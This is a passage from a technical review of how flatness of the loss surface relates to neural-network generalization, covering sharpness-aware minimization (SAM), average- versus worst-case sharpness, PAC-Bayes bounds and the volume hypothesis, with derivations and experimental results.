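$$\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|\,q_j \le \frac{\lambda_1}{2} - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

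The left side is a path norm in which each unit has a factor $q_j$ that depends on how much of the training data lies on each side of its boundary. Units that compute the same feature count as one. If the boundary passes through the middle of the data, $q_j$ is relatively large, so a low top eigenvalue keeps that unit's weights small. If the unit responds to almost none of the data, $q_j$ is close to zero, and the unit can have very large weights.

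For inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, a unit whose boundary is at distance $t$ from the centre has $q_j$ of roughly $(1-t)^{p+2}$. When $p = 10$ and $t = 0.9$, $q_j$ is about $10^{-12}$, so the limit barely restricts the unit. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, where exponentially many such units can fit, each responding to its own small region. Liang and colleagues call this pattern neural shattering.

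They prove that the generalization gap of these flat networks shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2p+2)}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, where $p$ is the number of input dimensions. But in the worst case it cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(p+1)}$, ignoring constants. Halving the gap in that case takes at least 45 times as many examples with 10 input dimensions, and more than $10^{15}$ times as many with 100. For networks with a low weight norm, the known bound on the gap falls as $n^{-1/4}$ in any number of dimensions, so 16 times as many examples halve the bound.

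Training does find such networks. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples of a linear rule in 10 dimensions, with label noise of variance 1. At a learning rate of 0.9 without weight decay, the top eigenvalue stayed near the stability limit of 2.2, each unit responded to at most 10% of the data, and the squared error was 1.105, about what fitting the noise gives. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, but in the first, keeping the top eigenvalue near 2.2 did not prevent overfitting.

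The shape of the data matters as much as the number of dimensions. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove that when all the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, a network with biases can fit any labels with a very low top eigenvalue. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, the eigenvalue is at most $1 + 3/n$. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 is stable up to a top eigenvalue of 5, so it can settle at a network that has memorized random labels.

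Switching to the trace does not solve this problem. Every point on a sphere is a corner of the convex hull, so Wen and colleagues' construction applies. With half the average squared error as the loss and labels of 1 and −1, the memorizing network has a trace of about 2.8, or 3.8 if the output has a bias too. Both values are below the limit of 5 that single-example SGD sets at the same learning rate. Wu and Su could prove good generalization for inputs on a sphere only because their networks have no biases, so no unit can single out one example.

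The guarantee from the top eigenvalue is much better when the inputs lie in a few flat regions of dimension $k$ within a larger space. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, whatever the dimension of the larger space. In an experiment with 50 input features and noisy labels, gradient descent reached a squared error of 1.02 against the true rule when the inputs covered a sphere, so it had fitted the noise. The error was 0.07 when the inputs lay on 20 lines. Most units responded to less than 10% of the inputs on the sphere, while many responded to 10% to 40% of the inputs on the lines.

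Real images lie between these extremes. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 MNIST digits and on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, labeling both by the same rule. The network trained on Gaussian inputs soon fitted its training labels exactly, while the one trained on digits resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. Networks under the same limit on the top eigenvalue can therefore memorize one data set and generalize well on another.

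## Training for average-case flatness compared with training for worst-case flatness

Researchers can also compare the two measures by training networks to be flat in one sense or the other and testing which do better on new data. The best-known method, SAM, disturbs the weights in roughly the worst direction and has improved image classifiers more than simple random noise has. But SAM works best when it computes the worst direction from only a few examples at a time, and with one example at a time it lowers the trace, which is the average-case measure. It is therefore hard to credit SAM's success to worst-case flatness, and flatness of either kind may not be the cause.

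### From an average-case bound to SAM

Neyshabur, who had argued for the average case in 2017, is one of the four authors of the SAM paper. Foret and colleagues start from the same kind of PAC-Bayes bound as in 2017 and turn it into a training method in six steps:

1. Under Gaussian noise on the weights, the expected loss on new data is at most the expected training loss plus a term that grows with the squared norm of the weights.
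2. They assume that noise doesn't lower the loss on new data, so the bound also covers the network without noise.
3. Nearly all the noise falls inside a ball of some radius $r$, so they replace the average over the noise with the maximum over the ball.
4. They replace the norm term, whose exact form depends on details of the proof, with ordinary weight decay.
5. To find the maximum cheaply, they treat the loss as linear inside the ball. The worst disturbance then points along the gradient $g$ and is $\hat\delta = r\,g/\|g\|$.
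6. They compute the gradient at the disturbed weights, ignoring the fact that $\hat\delta$ itself depends on $w$, and apply it to the original weights: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \hat\delta)$.

Step 3 replaces the average with the worst case, which only loosens the bound. Wen and colleagues point out that the theory therefore supports minimizing the average directly, although the method targets the maximum.

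The two-weight bowl from the first section shows what an update does. At the point $(0.1,\ 0)$ its gradient is $(0.5,\ 0.4)$. With a radius of 0.05, SAM moves uphill to $(0.139,\ 0.031)$, where the gradient is $(0.82,\ 0.71)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would go from $(0.1,\ 0)$ to $(0.05,\ -0.04)$, and SAM goes to $(0.018,\ -0.071)$. On any quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by

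$$1 + \frac{r\lambda}{\|g\|}.$$

Here the factor is 1.70 across the valley, where the curvature is 9, and 1.08 along it, where the curvature is 1. SAM therefore responds more strongly to directions with higher curvature. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### The gains from SAM

SAM set several records on image benchmarks when it appeared. These are some of the results of Foret and colleagues:

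| Network and data | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 60% noisy training labels | 51.8% | 9.5% |

For the two WideResNets, the ordinary runs trained for up to twice as many passes through the data, so SAM's extra computation doesn't explain the gain. SAM also changed the curvature as intended. In a WideResNet without batch normalization, the top eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest fell from as much as 11.4 to 2.6, so SAM changed the shape of the spectrum as well as its scale.

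SAM still improves accuracy in recent comparisons, but the size of the gain varies widely. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, found that on ImageNet SAM raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 74.3% to 79.2%, but that of a ResNet-50 only from 77.4% to 78.0%. Training with and without SAM made the same number of passes through the data, so SAM used about twice the computation. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report 81.1% with SAM and 79.9% without it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They also list published results for six variants of SAM on the same task, which range from 78.3% to 81.7%, with the highest from ASAM, which uses adaptive sharpness. Because these results come from different papers, the differences between variants may reflect other details of training.

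There is less evidence outside image classification. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, reported substantial gains for language models. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM on 42 tasks with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights late in training and requires almost no extra computation. SAM did better on most language tasks, and weight averaging did better on graph tasks, such as predicting missing links in a network. The benefit of each method depended on the data set and the architecture.

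### Three kinds of sharpness and the minima they favour

The derivation of SAM uses three measures of sharpness. The bound contains the average rise in loss, the training objective uses the worst rise, and the approximation uses the rise after one uphill step. When the radius is small, minimizing the average rise favours minima with a low trace, minimizing the worst rise favours a low top eigenvalue, and minimizing the rise after one uphill step favours a low smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

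Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has four weights:

$$L = F_1\,x_3^2 + F_2\,x_4^2,$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are positive, depend only on the other two weights, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $F_1$ is always the larger. The loss is zero whenever $x_3 = x_4 = 0$, so the minima form the floor of a valley. The weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the position on the floor, and the valley's walls have curvatures $2F_1$ and $2F_2$ there. For example, let $F_1 = 2 + x_1^2$ and $F_2 = 0.5 + (1-x_1)^2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1. The methods then end at different places:

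| Training method | Final $x_1$ | Top eigenvalue | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on all examples at once | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| SAM on one example at a time | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Exact minimization of the loss after one uphill step | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

SAM on all the examples at once (full-batch SAM) minimizes the top eigenvalue, even though its uphill step follows the gradient and not the direction of highest curvature. The reason is that the two directions come to coincide. SAM exaggerates the gradient in steep directions, so the weights keep overshooting the floor in the steepest direction, $x_3$, and bounce from one side to the other while the displacement in $x_4$ dies away. On a quadratic loss, Wen and colleagues prove that the bouncing settles at a distance of

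$$\frac{\eta\, r\, \lambda_1}{2 - \eta\lambda_1}$$

from the minimum, provided that $\eta\lambda_1$ is below 1. In the two-weight bowl, with the learning rate and radius used above, this distance is 0.041. Once the gradient points along $x_3$, each uphill step lands where the loss is about $F_1r^2$, and the update moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ towards a lower $F_1$. Nothing disturbs $x_4$, so $F_2$ has no influence.

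When each update uses one training example, SAM lowers the trace instead. Suppose one example has the loss $F_1x_3^2$ and the other has $F_2x_4^2$. On the first example, the uphill step has to go along $x_3$, so the update lowers $F_1$. On the second, it has to go along $x_4$, so the update lowers $F_2$. Over many updates, SAM lowers $F_1 + F_2$, which is half the trace.

Exactly minimizing the loss after one uphill step leads to a different minimum because the weights can settle slightly away from it, where the gradient points in the direction of least curvature and the uphill step raises the loss least. SAM does not exploit this because step 6 ignores how the uphill direction depends on the weights. In theory, the approximations in steps 5 and 6 would each lead to the wrong minimum on their own, but together they make full-batch SAM minimize the top eigenvalue after all.

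These theorems require a connected, smooth surface of minima, a small learning rate $\eta$ and a small radius $r$. The drift towards flatter minima begins only once the network almost fits the training data, and takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta r^2)$, so halving the radius quadruples the number of steps. The theorems cover full-batch SAM and SAM on single examples. People use batch sizes in between, and Wen and colleagues note that for these the gradient need not line up with the top eigenvector.

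### Why small groups of examples help

SAM's benefit depends heavily on how many examples it uses to choose each disturbance. Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different group sizes $m$, and smaller groups tended to give lower test error. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, choosing one disturbance for the whole training set hardly improved on ordinary training, while choosing one for each group of 128 examples did much better.

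As the groups shrink towards a single example, SAM moves from lowering the top eigenvalue to lowering the trace, and test accuracy improves. Together with the theorems, this suggests that SAM works because it lowers average-case sharpness, which Wen and colleagues consider the measure most likely to matter for practical performance.

The inference is plausible but leaves a large gap between single examples and groups of 128. For a network with one output that fits its training data perfectly, the Hessian on a group of 128 examples has up to 128 nonzero eigenvalues, so its top eigenvalue can be anywhere from 1/128 of the trace to all of it, depending on how similar the examples' gradients are. Nobody has proved that SAM on groups of this size lowers the trace.

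Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected two simpler explanations for why small groups help. The first was that small groups make batch normalization noisier, which can reduce overfitting. But small groups also helped in networks with group normalization, which processes each image separately. The second was that a single uphill step finds the maximum more accurately on a small group. The step was more accurate there, but training with a more accurate search on large groups did not help.

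They propose instead that computing SAM's uphill step on small groups of examples changes the path of training. They analyze a diagonal linear network and a version of SAM whose uphill step is proportional to the gradient. At a perfect fit, every example has zero gradient, so the uphill step vanishes and SAM can stop there, however sharp the minimum. Any benefit must therefore come from the path SAM takes. In this model, smaller starting weights lead gradient descent to sparser solutions, and SAM has nearly the same effect as shrinking the starting weights. The shrinkage depends on the radius and on the training loss added up over the whole run. Its exponent is about $n$ times larger for SAM on single examples than for SAM on all $n$ examples at once (full-batch SAM). In their experiment, SAM on single examples generalized much better than ordinary training, while full-batch SAM did about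 the same as ordinary training.

However, this model can't distinguish an explanation based on the path from one based on the trace. As the previous section showed, sparser solutions of a diagonal linear network also have a lower trace when the weights are balanced, so both explanations predict the same outcome. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) still describes the reason small groups help as not fully understood.

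Results from deep networks count more clearly against a simple link between flatness and generalization. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with and without SAM, using batches of 128 and 1,024. All the networks fit the training data perfectly and had the same weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with SAM on large batches was flatter than the one trained without SAM on small batches, but had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17%). The corresponding errors on CIFAR-100 were 28.31% and 25.06%. Worst-case sharpness, measured on groups of 128 examples at several radii, did not correctly rank all the networks by test error at any radius. At a fixed batch size, though, the network trained with SAM was flatter and had lower test error.

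The timing of SAM's effect fits the theory better. On CIFAR-100, SAM gave a significant benefit when it was switched on only for the last part of training, but none when it was used for up to the first 70% and then switched off. This is expected if SAM acts mainly by moving the network along the valley floor after the network has nearly fitted the data. The network switched to SAM late also stayed in the same basin as the one trained without SAM, with no barrier of high loss between them. The path explanation allows a late benefit too, because the loss that SAM adds up over the final passes can be enough to matter.

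### Random noise against worst-case disturbance

If average-case flatness were the source of SAM's benefit, training with random noise on the weights should help too. So far, simple versions of this have done worse than SAM. Foret and colleagues replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of fixed length in a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy was lower than with SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added random noise before computing each gradient, which takes about half as much compute as SAM because each update needs only one gradient. This method improved only marginally on ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

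These results are the opposite of what the bound predicts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the bound is looser for SAM on groups of 128 than for random noise or full-batch SAM, yet of the three, only SAM on groups of 128 clearly works.

However, simple random noise is a weak way to train for average-case flatness, partly because it raises the loss so little. At minimum A from the earlier example, which has one steep direction among 1,000, a random disturbance raises the loss only 1/909 as much as the worst disturbance of the same length. Random noise therefore has to be much larger than SAM's uphill step to have a comparable effect.

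The other problem is that a single draw of noise gives a very noisy gradient. For a small disturbance $\delta$ with standard deviation $s$ in each weight,

$$\nabla L(w+\delta) \approx \nabla L(w) + H\delta + \text{a term that averages } \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\nabla\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Only the last term pushes the weights towards a lower trace. It shrinks with $s^2$, while the middle term, which is zero on average and only adds noise, shrinks with $s$. At a small noise level, the middle term is therefore usually much larger than the last. Averaging the gradients at $w+\delta$ and $w-\delta$ removes the middle term exactly and takes the same amount of compute as SAM. Low-pass filtering SGD, by Bisla and colleagues, instead averages the gradient over several draws of noise. Using a single draw per update therefore fails partly because of the training method, so its failure is weak evidence against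 average-case flatness.

Researchers have also penalized the trace itself, with little success. According to Kaddour and colleagues, an earlier method by Sankar and colleagues needed 5 to 10 forward and backward passes per update to estimate the trace, and it improved results by at most 0.27% in six of seven experiments. This is more direct evidence than the noise trials provide, because the penalty targets the average-case measure.

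Despite these results, SAM and training with noise are closely related mathematically. Möllenhoff and Khan derived SAM as a relaxation of the expected loss under noise, meaning that an easier upper limit takes the place of the expectation. A simple version of the idea takes one line. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] \le \max_{\delta}\Big\{L(w+\delta) - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2s^2}\Big\} + \frac{d}{2}.$$

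This holds because the average of the expression in braces cannot exceed its maximum, and the average of $\|\delta\|^2/2s^2$ is $d/2$. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so lowering the maximum lowers an upper bound on the expected loss. If we treat the loss as linear, as in step 5, the maximum lies at $\delta = s^2 g$. This is SAM's uphill step, except that its length is proportional to the gradient's norm instead of fixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this version, and its test error was close to that of standard SAM, at 4.15% against 3.94% on CIFAR-10 and 19.30% against 19.22% on CIFAR-100.

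But training on an upper bound can favour different minima from training on the average. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, the maximum in the formula equals the loss there if the top eigenvalue is at most $1/s^2$, and is infinite otherwise. It therefore restricts the top eigenvalue but doesn't otherwise depend on the trace. So deriving SAM from the average case doesn't show that SAM finds the minima with the lowest average-case sharpness.

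### A more exact search for the worst direction

If SAM worked by reducing worst-case sharpness, a better search for the worst disturbance should improve it. Foret and colleagues tested this by taking several uphill steps before each update, and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Uphill steps | Gradients per update | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.77% | 16.72% |
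| 2 | 3 | 2.76% | 16.59% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.73% | 16.62% |
| 5 | 6 | 2.77% | 16.60% |

Extra search steps made no difference on CIFAR-10 and gave a very small improvement on CIFAR-100, with up to three times the computation. Yet they did find much worse disturbances. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness was about 13 times higher with five steps than with one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found no noticeable improvement from ten steps. The best radius on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.1 to 0.05, presumably because a more effective search can raise the loss by the same amount within a smaller radius.

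Foret and colleagues also tried a more exact gradient, restoring the terms that step 6 leaves out, but the test error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 went up. They had no explanation. One possible explanation, based on the theorems above, is that a more exact gradient brings training closer to minimizing the loss after one uphill step, which favours a low smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

In these experiments, SAM's one-step perturbation works about as well as a much closer approximation to its stated objective. This weakens the idea that SAM succeeds because it finds the worst case. The result is also hard to use as support for the average case, because a poor search for the maximum is not the same as an average.

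### The worst direction depends on the norm

Worst-case sharpness also requires choosing how to measure the size of a disturbance. SAM normally uses the disturbance's Euclidean length across all the weights together. Zhong and colleagues compared this with the spectral norm of each layer's disturbance, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input.

The two norms give different worst directions even for the same gradient. Suppose that a layer has four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix, and the gradient is

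$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the Euclidean length of the disturbance is at most 1, the loss rises fastest when the disturbance is proportional to the gradient, with diagonal entries of 0.95 and 0.32. If the spectral norm is at most 1, the loss rises fastest with diagonal entries of 1 and 1. The Euclidean disturbance is concentrated in the direction where the gradient is strongest, while the spectral disturbance is equally strong in every direction where the gradient is nonzero.

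Zhong and colleagues combined the two kinds of uphill step with different optimizers for the update itself. One of these was Muon, which makes a similar adjustment to the update by giving all of a matrix's directions equal strength. The results are ImageNet accuracies averaged over three runs:

| Uphill step | Vision transformer, AdamW | Vision transformer, Muon | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-50, Muon |
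|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| Euclidean | 79.2% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Spectral | 78.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% | 78.6% |

(SGD here uses the same separate form of weight decay as AdamW.)

For both architectures, the spectral step was better with Muon and the Euclidean step was better with the other optimizers. Some of the differences are small, but together they suggest that no single norm gives the right worst case. Anyone claiming that worst-case flatness governs generalization would have to specify a norm and explain why the best norm changes with the optimizer. Average-case sharpness has a similar problem, because it depends on the shape of the noise.

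The same experiment also shows that a network with a smaller generalization gap can have lower test accuracy. With AdamW, the vision transformer trained with the spectral step had a gap of 10.6 percentage points between training and test accuracy, compared with 11.9 points for the Euclidean step, but its test accuracy was lower because it fitted the training data less well. Trials that report only test accuracy therefore do not directly test a theory of the generalization gap.

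### Good regularizers and good explanations

A regularizer is anything added to training to improve results on new data. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that makes a good regularizer and one that explains generalization. Penalizing the first kind improves the network in a particular setting. The second kind has to vary with generalization across many trained networks, including those trained without the penalty. Weight decay, for example, often improves test accuracy, but rescaling the weights can greatly change the squared norm it penalizes without changing the network's outputs. Cheng and colleagues would expect a quantity that explains generalization well to be a promising regularizer, but a quantity may be useful to penalize without explaining much about generalization.

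Training for flatness also changes other things about a network. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM also simplifies a network's internal signals. They counted how many independent directions (principal components) account for 99% of the variation in the signals at a given layer. At a middle layer of a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the number was 387 with standard training and 250 with SAM. In a simple two-layer network, they traced the drop to hidden units that SAM had switched off entirely.

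This side effect does not explain SAM's success either. As the radius increased, the number of directions kept falling, but the test error fell and then rose again. Forcing the signals into fewer directions by other means did not improve generalization. A by-product of a successful method can easily be mistaken for the cause of its success, and this could also happen with sharpness.

SAM's large gains with noisy labels may also have little to do with the width of the final minimum. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with 60% noisy labels, SAM did better than ordinary training, but later in training it too began to fit the wrong labels and its test error rose. To keep SAM's advantage, training therefore has to stop early, before it reaches a minimum. SAM seems to help here by slowing memorization during training rather than by finding a wider minimum.

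Methods can also improve generalization without lowering the sharpness that people usually measure. Kaddour and colleagues computed the top eigenvalue for two tasks on which weight averaging and SAM both improved results:

| Task | Ordinary training | Weight averaging | SAM | SAM with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Summarizing computer code | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

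On the code task, weight averaging did about as well as SAM without changing the top eigenvalue. But the combined method had the lowest top eigenvalue and the best results on both tasks, so the evidence that worst-case flatness matters is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues did not report the trace, which could have fallen even where the top eigenvalue did not.

In the largest of these studies, Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. For every combination of architecture, batch size and learning rate, a larger radius tended to give a lower top eigenvalue, but test accuracy could get worse when the radius became too large. If a lower top eigenvalue were enough for better generalization, accuracy should have kept improving as the radius grew.

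Deng and Pang also derive a limit on the top eigenvalue at minima where SAM is stable,

$$\lambda_1 \le \sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2r\eta^2}},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\Gamma$ is a limit on the average length of the gradient. The proof assumes squared loss and a network that behaves almost linearly near a perfect fit. Across all their networks, they then compared test accuracy with the part of this limit that depends on the training settings, $\sqrt[3]{b/(2r\eta^2)}$. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for both architectures, which they present as evidence that the quantity is closely associated with generalization.

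The sign of this correlation is a problem for the flatness explanation. A higher value of the quantity means a higher limit on sharpness, so accuracy was highest at the settings where the theory allows the sharpest minima. This is probably because the grid included many radii and learning rates that were too large for good training, and larger values of either lower the limit. Even so, in a study intended to connect SAM's flatness with generalization, the settings that force the flattest minima usually had the lowest test accuracy across the whole grid.

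## Volume and the spread of curvature as other meanings of average width

So far, average width has meant the average rise in loss under random noise, which depends on the trace when the noise is small. It could also mean the volume of the low-loss region around the trained weights. Trace and volume can rank minima in opposite orders, because a single steep direction can dominate the trace while many flat directions dominate the volume. Two measures proposed in 2025 depart further from both the average and the maximum. One counts the directions that the training data determine, and the other measures how uneven the curvatures are. In the experiments that introduced them, both correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the trace did, but the design of the comparisons favoured the new measures.

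### Sums of curvatures and products of widths

Suppose that a minimum is a quadratic bowl with positive curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, and that we tolerate a rise in loss of up to $\varepsilon$. Moving a distance $c$ along principal direction $i$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_i c^2$, so we can move $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ either way. The region within the tolerance is an ellipsoid with these half-widths, and its volume is their product times $B_d$, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Taking logarithms gives

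$$\ln \mathrm{vol} = \ln B_d + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\varepsilon) - \frac12\sum_i \ln\lambda_i.$$

The last sum is the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Doubling a curvature of 2,000 adds 2,000 to the trace and doubling one of 0.01 adds 0.01, but either change divides the volume by $\sqrt2$.

A minimum with a curvature of 1 in all 1,000 directions has a trace of 1,000. An uneven minimum with a curvature of 2,000 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999 has a trace of about 2,010, so it is about twice as sharp on average. But the uneven minimum is ten times wider in 999 directions and only about 45 times narrower in the other, so its volume is about $10^{997}$ times larger. In general, among bowls with the same trace, the one with equal curvatures has the smallest volume.

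Like average-case sharpness, volume can be justified theoretically with a PAC-Bayes bound. We can choose the posterior to be the prior restricted to the low-loss region $A$. The posterior density is then $1/P(A)$ times the prior density everywhere in $A$, so the KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/P(A))$. The bound needs no separate norm term, because a region far from the centre of the prior has low prior probability. The bound is still usually vacuous. If $P(A)$ is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and there are 50,000 training examples, the last term in the sharper of the two inequalities given earlier is 4.8.

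Rescaling can also change the volume. Multiplying a layer of $n_1$ weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's $n_2$ weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. The volume stays the same in the two-weight network, but in a network with 784 inputs, 40 hidden units and 10 outputs, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies it by about $10^{9{,}320}$.

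### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find solutions that take up a lot of weight space, and that such solutions generalize well. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the mechanism behind it as an architecture that gives simple functions more volume and an optimizer that samples without bias from weights with low loss.

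The strongest version of the hypothesis is that training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior, so a solution's probability depends only on its loss and the prior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Within a single basin, for example, gradient descent approaches the minimum much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, which distorts the distribution of weights. They find it more plausible that the hypothesis holds between separate basins.

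The volume of a function can be defined without reference to any one minimum. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, use the prior probability $P(f)$, the chance that a network with random initial weights computes the function $f$. $P(f)$ includes every set of weights that computes $f$, including all rescaled versions.

A short argument connects this probability to generalization. A function with error rate $u$ fits $m$ random training examples with probability at most $(1-u)^m$, which is at most $e^{-mu}$. If we allow each function a failure probability of $\eta P(f)$, the failures add up to at most $\eta$. So with probability at least $1-\eta$, every function that fits the training set perfectly has an error of at most

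$$\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\eta)}{m}.$$

With $P(f) = 10^{-100}$, $\eta = 0.05$ and 5,000 examples, the limit is 4.7%. With 500 examples it is 47%.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues tested the prior on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 500 and 5,000 training images. They used a small fully connected network and, for CIFAR-10, also a ResNet-50. To get networks that fit the training images but generalize badly, they added wrongly labelled images, at most as many as the original training images, much like the confusion sets of 2017. The logarithm of the prior followed test accuracy closely. Flatness was a much noisier predictor, and for the fully connected network its correlation with test accuracy could break down when they trained with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, a method that seeks flat regions. Adam weakened the correlation less for the ResNet-50.

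They also rescaled the fully connected network while training it on MNIST. The network reached zero training error after 140 passes through the data, and its sharpness then kept falling although its function no longer changed. After 639 passes, they rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9. The sharpness jumped, while the prior at first stayed the same. Steep gradients then briefly changed the network's function, but it soon returned to nearly the same function and prior, and the sharpness fell again. This suggests that ordinary training moves away from such badly scaled weights.

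The prior $P(f)$ is stable under rescaling by construction, because the trained weights do not enter its calculation. Zhang, Reid and colleagues estimated it using a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network, and applied it to the labels that the trained network assigned to the training and test images. The good correlation is evidence that the architecture makes correct labellings of these images far more probable than partly wrong ones, but we can infer little from it about the width of any particular minimum. Their main flatness measure was the worst-case search of Keskar and colleagues, so its failures are not evidence against average-case sharpness.

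### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the local volume around a set of trained weights. The region they measure includes every point they can reach by moving in a straight line from those weights without changing the network's outputs by more than a set amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01. They then compute the probability that a random initialization lands in this region. The method needs no correct labels, because it compares the perturbed network's outputs with those of the trained network.

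The basic estimate, which they adapt from Huang and colleagues, draws random directions, finds the distance $R$ to the edge of the region in each, and averages $R^d$. In principle this average is unbiased, but in practice it is almost always far too low. In a quadratic bowl, a random direction has a curvature close to the average of all the curvatures, so

$$R \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon d}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}}.$$

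The typical distance therefore depends on the trace, while the volume depends on the product of the widths. Suppose half of 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1.99 and the other half 0.01. The trace and the typical distance are the same as for an even minimum, with a curvature of 1 in every direction, but the true volume is $10^{425}$ times larger. Even the longest of 1,000 random distances would typically raise the volume estimate by a factor of only about $10^{34}$. An experiment that estimates volume from plain random directions may therefore mostly measure average-case sharpness.

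Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more directions in which the region is wide, using curvature estimates that the Adam optimizer already stores. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so a larger estimate is almost certainly better. With this method, they estimate the chance of randomly drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 12 decimal digits per weight. They do not know how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

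The test of generalization compared two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, both trained on CIFAR-10. One copy had an extra training term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both reached low training loss, but this "poisoned" copy generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume had been the larger of the two for much of the run and fell below the other's after around 30,000 steps, when its loss on new images also began to diverge strongly. The result supports the hypothesis, but the poisoned network also had to satisfy the extra term, which could by itself reduce its volume.

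### Training on more data gives smaller volumes

Adding correctly labelled data can test that explanation. In November 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compared networks trained on different amounts of data, measuring them all on the loss surface of the same small training set. It used 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's weights, to estimate the volume of the region where the training loss stays below 0.1 (0.01 for modular arithmetic).

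On the loss surface of a small training set, the networks trained on only that set had the largest volumes and generalized worst. For a fully connected network on MNIST, test accuracy was 67.5% after training on 0.1% of the images and 97.7% after training on all of them. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 23.0% and 75.5%. On the smallest MNIST set (60 images), the networks trained on all the data were also sharper by most summaries of the random distances, including the mean and the minimum. So this is a counterexample to average width as well as to volume.

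The image tasks support the first half of the volume hypothesis and contradict the second. Training found the largest of the compared minima at every data size, but the largest minima were not the ones that generalized best. In a two-dimensional spiral task and in modular arithmetic, training on larger data sets sometimes found minima smaller than those from even more data. The researchers suggest that there may be many such small minima, whose volumes add up. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring individual minima.

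The study also weakens the evidence from poisoned networks. Learning additional examples reduces the volume even when their labels are correct and generalization improves, so a small volume need not indicate bad generalization. But a small amount of poisoned data, with wrong labels, reduced the volume significantly more than the same amount of correctly labeled data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% was generally enough to make a noticeable difference.

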